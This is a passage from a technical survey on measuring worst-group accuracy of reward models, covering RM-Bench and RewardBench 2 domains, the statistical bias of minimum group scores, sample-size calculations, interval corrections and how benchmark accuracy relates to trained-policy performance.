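CVaR and group DRO only reweight existing preference pairs, so they can't prepare a reward model for prompts or responses absent from the data. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with slightly altered pairs, but its penalty won't make up for missing evidence about what a small population wants.

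A sensible compromise would be to average each annotator's losses across their pairs before taking the worst case. Suppose everyone judges 20 pairs and 10% of all labels are wrong at random. In the simple noise model, mislabelled pairs then make up about 20% of the training weight under CVaR over the worst fifth of annotators, compared with 50% under CVaR over the worst fifth of pairs. The benefit comes from pooling 20 judgments per person, as it did when flagging annotators by their errors. The method needs annotator identities but no demographic labels, and none of these experiments tests it on a reward model.

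## Measuring worst-group accuracy on a reward-model benchmark

Comparing these methods requires estimating worst-group accuracy well. This is harder than estimating average accuracy, because each group has fewer test pairs than the full benchmark and because the lowest of several noisy group scores tends to fall below the lowest true group accuracy.

### The prompts and styles of RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, describe a benchmark of 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong response. The last column of the table gives the standard error of a domain's score, in percentage points, if the true accuracy is 75% and each prompt counts once:

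| Domain | Prompts | Right response | Wrong response | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | Factually correct | Contains a planted factual error | 3.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 157 | Helps with a harmless request | Refuses | 3.5 |
| Code | 228 | Passes the unit tests | Fails them | 2.9 |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | Refuses | Gives harmful information | 2.6 |
| Mathematics | 529 | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | 1.9 |

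Liu and colleagues also give a count of 183 for chat, which would lower its standard error to 3.2 points.

Liu and colleagues wrote every response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of the right response with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The hard score is the mean accuracy over the three comparisons in which the right response has the plainer style. Of the nearly 40 models they tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average, 70.1%, but its hard score was only 46.6%.

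The difference in style varies a lot between domains. In chat, a concise correct response averages 40 tokens and an incorrect response with Markdown averages 489. In code, the averages are 503 and 658. Yet Skywork's hard scores were only 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, probably because errors in these domains are so hard for the model to detect that even a small difference in style can decide the ranking. A low hard score can therefore come from a strong style bias or from difficulty detecting errors.

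### The lowest observed score is usually too low

Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 75% in all five domains. Each observed score will be somewhat above or below 75%, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the five. With the standard errors in the table and a normal approximation, this lowest score averages 71.5% over repeated test sets and falls below 72% in 55% of them. Chat scores lowest about twice as often as mathematics (26% against 13%), only because it has fewer prompts.

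The expected minimum falls as we add groups, and it falls faster if we create them by dividing a fixed set of prompts:

| Groups | Expected lowest score, 200 prompts per group | Expected lowest score, 1,327 prompts split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| 10 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| 20 | 69.3 | 65.1 |

The model is the same in every row, so worst-group scores are not comparable between benchmarks that differ in the number or size of their groups.

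The bias is also larger when the groups' true accuracies are closer together. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on code and 85% everywhere else, code will almost always have the lowest score, and the expected minimum is 70%. If group DRO then brings all five domains to 75%, true worst-group accuracy rises by 5 points, but the expected observed minimum rises by only 1.5, from 70% to 71.5%. Comparing observed minimums therefore understates the benefit of a method that evens out the groups.

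Counting comparisons instead of prompts would make the scores look more precise than they are. The hard score for chat uses 387 comparisons, which would give a standard error of 2.2 points if the comparisons were independent. But the three comparisons from one prompt share the same facts and the same planted error. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error is 3.1 points.

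None of these figures include the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues found that the overall hard score had a standard deviation across five seeds of 1.2 points with ordinary training and 2.5 points with either set of reweighted pairs.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

Suppose one reward model has 75% accuracy on a group and another has 78%. To detect this difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, when each model is tested on its own sample, the number of pairs per model is

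n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.03² ≈ 3,100

This is almost six times the size of RM-Bench's largest domain. In an unpaired comparison with a model at 75% accuracy, the mathematics domain has enough prompts to detect an improvement of about 7 percentage points, and the chat domain has enough to detect one of about 13.

Testing both models on the same pairs usually helps. Pairs that both models rank correctly, or both rank wrongly, tell us nothing about which model is better. The sample needed therefore depends on d, the share of pairs on which exactly one of them is right:

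| Share of pairs on which one model is right | Pairs needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|
| 36% (independent errors) | About 3,100 |
| 10% | About 870 |
| 5% | About 430 |

Two reward models trained from the same starting model on the same data will probably make many of the same mistakes, so d may be small. McNemar's test, the standard paired test, needs only the number of items that only the first model gets right and the number that only the second gets right. Other researchers can't run the test if a paper reports only one percentage per domain.

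Nemotron-340B-Reward, for example, had the third-highest average of the models Liu and colleagues tested, but its lowest score across the four main domains, 59.4% on code, was the best among the top 20. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average, scored 54.5% on code. If each prompt were scored as right or wrong, the unpaired standard error of this 4.9-point difference would be 4.6 points. Averaging nine comparisons per prompt reduces the error somewhat, but we can't tell how much pairing would help without results for each prompt.

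### Intervals and other corrections

The ordinary 95% interval around the lowest score is misleading because the group was chosen using the same data. With five groups, a simple alternative is to compute a 99% interval for each. By the Bonferroni inequality, all five intervals contain their groups' true accuracies at least 95% of the time. When they do, the lowest true accuracy lies between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit.

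Suppose the observed scores are 72% on chat, 74% on code, 76% on mathematics, 70% on harmless safety prompts and 78% on harmful ones. The ordinary interval around the lowest score runs from 63% to 77%, and the simultaneous interval runs from 61% to 79%. The simultaneous interval reflects the uncertainty accurately but is too wide to separate most pairs of models.

When comparisons are correlated, a bootstrap can estimate the standard errors by resampling whole prompts and keeping all nine comparisons from each. When people supply the labels, it should resample annotators too. For example, if 50 annotators judge 20 pairs each and the correlation within an annotator is 0.1, the standard error at 75% accuracy is 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 independent pairs. Taking the minimum of each resample doesn't give a good interval for the true minimum, because resampling adds more noise to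 scores that already differ by chance.

Shrinkage moves each score towards the overall mean, by more when the group is small:

adjusted score = mean + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (score − mean)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across groups. With a mean of 75% and τ = 3 points, a score of 68% shrinks to 72.3% for chat and 70.0% for mathematics. The same observed score is stronger evidence of a problem in mathematics because that group is larger. But shrinkage could hide a real failure in a small group, so the adjusted score shouldn't replace the raw one.

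A fourth option is to choose the worst group on one half of the prompts and score it on the other half. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that group's accuracy, and it averages 75% in the example with equal domains. However, splitting the prompts increases the standard error, to about 5.4 points for chat with 65 prompts. The chosen group may also not be the true worst group, in which case the estimate is too high for the true minimum.

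Whichever correction is used, publishing every group's score and sample size lets readers compute their own confidence intervals and check whether the lowest group's score is clearly below the others.

### Selecting a checkpoint adds optimism

For a single model chosen in advance, the lowest observed group accuracy is, on average, below the true worst-group accuracy. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy biases that checkpoint's score upward, because the selection partly favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by sampling error.

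Suppose 20 checkpoints all have 75% true accuracy in each of the five domains, and their errors are independent. Each checkpoint's expected worst-group score is 71.5%, but the highest of the 20 scores averages 75.0%. With 100 checkpoints, the highest score averages 76.0%, which is above the true accuracy. On fresh prompts, the selected checkpoint would average 71.5% again. In practice, checkpoints share validation prompts and much of their training, so their errors are correlated and selection inflates the score less.

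Scoring the chosen checkpoint on separate test prompts removes this optimism. A fair comparison still depends on how many settings researchers try for each method. Group DRO has a step size for its group weights that average-loss training lacks, so researchers may try many more settings for it. If they then report validation scores, the larger search alone can produce an apparent gain.

### When disagreement sets the ceiling

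A benchmark score also depends on how predictable the labels are. If an annotator chooses response A with probability p, no model can predict a new judgment with accuracy above the larger of p and 1 − p. In a group where annotators split 65 to 35 on every pair, the maximum accuracy is 65%.

Suppose a model scores 62% on this group and 70% on another group with a ceiling of 95%. Accuracy is lower on the first group, but the model has already gained 12 of the 15 points between chance and the ceiling. On the second group it has gained only 20 of 45, so that group has far more room for improvement. For the same reason, excess loss is a better training target than raw loss when noise floors differ.

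Estimating the ceiling takes several judgments per pair. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of responses to open-ended questions, with 25 annotators for each example. The annotators often disagreed about which of two responses was better. Even 25 votes slightly overestimate the ceiling, because an evenly split population produces an average majority of 58%. With three votes, the average majority is 75%, so people can seem to have a fairly clear preference when they are evenly split.

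Scoring against the majority vote raises the highest accuracy a reward model can expect to reach. If 60% of people prefer A, a single judgment favours A 60% of the time, but the majority of 25 does so 85% of the time. However, the score then doesn't reflect the preferences of the other 40%, a problem shared by the survey labels based on each country's most common answer.

Jiang and colleagues also report that reward models are less well calibrated to human ratings where annotators disagree about responses of similar overall quality. The human ratings are themselves less certain there, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the models rank these pairs less accurately than they could.

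RM-Bench largely avoids this problem in code and mathematics, where unit tests and known answers determine the labels. A score near 30% in those domains is therefore much stronger evidence about the reward model than the same score on questions of taste.

### What current measurements compare

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102), where questions have several equally good answers. In Malik and colleagues' results for existing models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average, 84.1%. It scores 98.4% on focus but 66.3% on precise instruction following.

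That domain has the lowest score for all 21 of the leading models listed, which would be very unlikely if the domains were equally difficult. Programs check whether each response obeys the instruction, so annotator disagreement can't explain the low scores. Ranking the models by their lowest domain score moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from fifth place to second.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to different stated preferences. Each of its 1,097 instances starts with four responses that differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models then write a prompt to suit each response. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring each instance to 12 prompts.

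The best reward model in pairwise comparisons, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, has these accuracies, in per cent:

| Measure | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right response against one other | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Right response against all three others | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 49.2 |

If the three comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70% would give 34% on the stricter measure. The actual score is higher because a response that beats one alternative tends to beat the others. Among the 24 configurations, a much larger language model that ranked the responses directly scored highest on the stricter measure, at 49.3%. But that model gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

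Zhou and Li suspect that reasoning is difficult because mathematical derivations and code leave less room for stylistic variation. The low reasoning score may therefore reflect how similar the responses are. The preferences also didn't come from human annotators, which matters more for worst-group training. A model could do well by following explicit instructions about style and still misjudge a minority's preferences when they aren't stated in the prompt.

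*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares reward models with demographic groups. One of its datasets has survey answers from 60 groups of Americans on 493 questions. Elle scores every possible answer with seven reward models, converts each model's scores into a probability distribution with the softmax function, and measures its distance from each group's distribution of answers. The groups' rankings were fairly consistent across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

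This measures similarity between distributions, not accuracy. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Tripling both rewards changes these to 95% and 5%, although the model still ranks the answers the same way. A model with a narrow range of rewards produces a nearly even distribution, which will match divided groups better than united ones. This could explain part of the consistency between models, so the group rankings are weak evidence about which group's preference pairs a model would get wrong.

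*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used eight reward models to score 2,000 research paper abstracts from each of eight fields. Every model's mean reward differed significantly between fields, which the paper interprets as unfairness towards occupational groups. But each abstract answers a different prompt, and reward levels aren't comparable between prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change how its responses rank.

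Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, use real votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' responses, but they evaluate language models instead of reward models. They group the votes by prompt language. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for choosing among the language models. The ordinary method put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while maximizing the worst group's win rate spread it over four models. As they allowed larger changes in the group proportions, the worst group's win rate on held-out votes improved, and the win rates of the groups already doing best fell modestly.

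They also measured how often two groups, drawn according to their share of votes, preferred different models. For the five model pairs with the most disagreement, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. Because these pairs were picked from a long list for their high disagreement, chance probably inflates their figures, as it does for the worst group. Even so, the disagreement mostly follows a division between English and other languages.

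The table summarizes what each measurement can support:

| Source | Groups | Quantity measured | Accuracy on a group's own preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Prompt domain and style | Accuracy on right and wrong responses | No, one standard for everyone |
| Malik and colleagues | Prompt domain | Mostly accuracy among four responses | No, one standard for everyone |
| Zhou and Li | Prompt domain | Accuracy on stated style preferences | No, the preferences are synthetic |
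| Elle | Demographic group | Similarity of answer distributions | No |
| Song and colleagues | Academic field | Mean reward | No |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Prompt language or ethnic group | Win rates of language models | No, but the votes come from the groups |

The first three rows measure accuracy on labels within prompt groups, so they can be used to evaluate training that protects prompt domains. Evaluating protection for annotator groups requires held-out preference pairs from those annotators.

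### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Developers ultimately care about the responses that a reward model selects or trains a policy to write. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tasks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 average and its average on these tasks was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model's task is much like the one on the benchmark.

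The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, as long as they matched the policy's training set-up. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different language models or were trained on prompts from different sources. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

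Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The evidence doesn't support their summary's description of this relationship as strong. The p-value implies about 12 data points, which apparently come from four reward models tested on three kinds of task. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85.

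Other studies find that accuracy is an incomplete guide to policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between the two, and finds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce different policies. For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and policy performance on one benchmark. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that also counts whether the reward model's written reasoning is sound.

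Part of this difference may come from the narrow range of accuracies, all between 73% and 76%. If the true accuracies and the measurement error each had a standard deviation of 1 point, even a perfect correlation would be measured as about 0.71. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that large differences in accuracy are unimportant.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provides the most direct support for looking at weak groups. It compares benchmark scores with human preferences for the resulting policies. Among the measures on human preference data, accuracy was the best predictor. Summarizing each reward model by a lower quantile of its scores instead of the average increased the correlation for nearly every measure. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak.

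This result favours looking at low scores, but not necessarily the lowest one. A low quantile depends less on chance error in one group's score than the minimum does, so it may predict better partly because it is less noisy. The policies were also judged by overall human preference. A reward model could produce a policy that people prefer on average but that serves a small group badly, and testing for that would require votes from that group.
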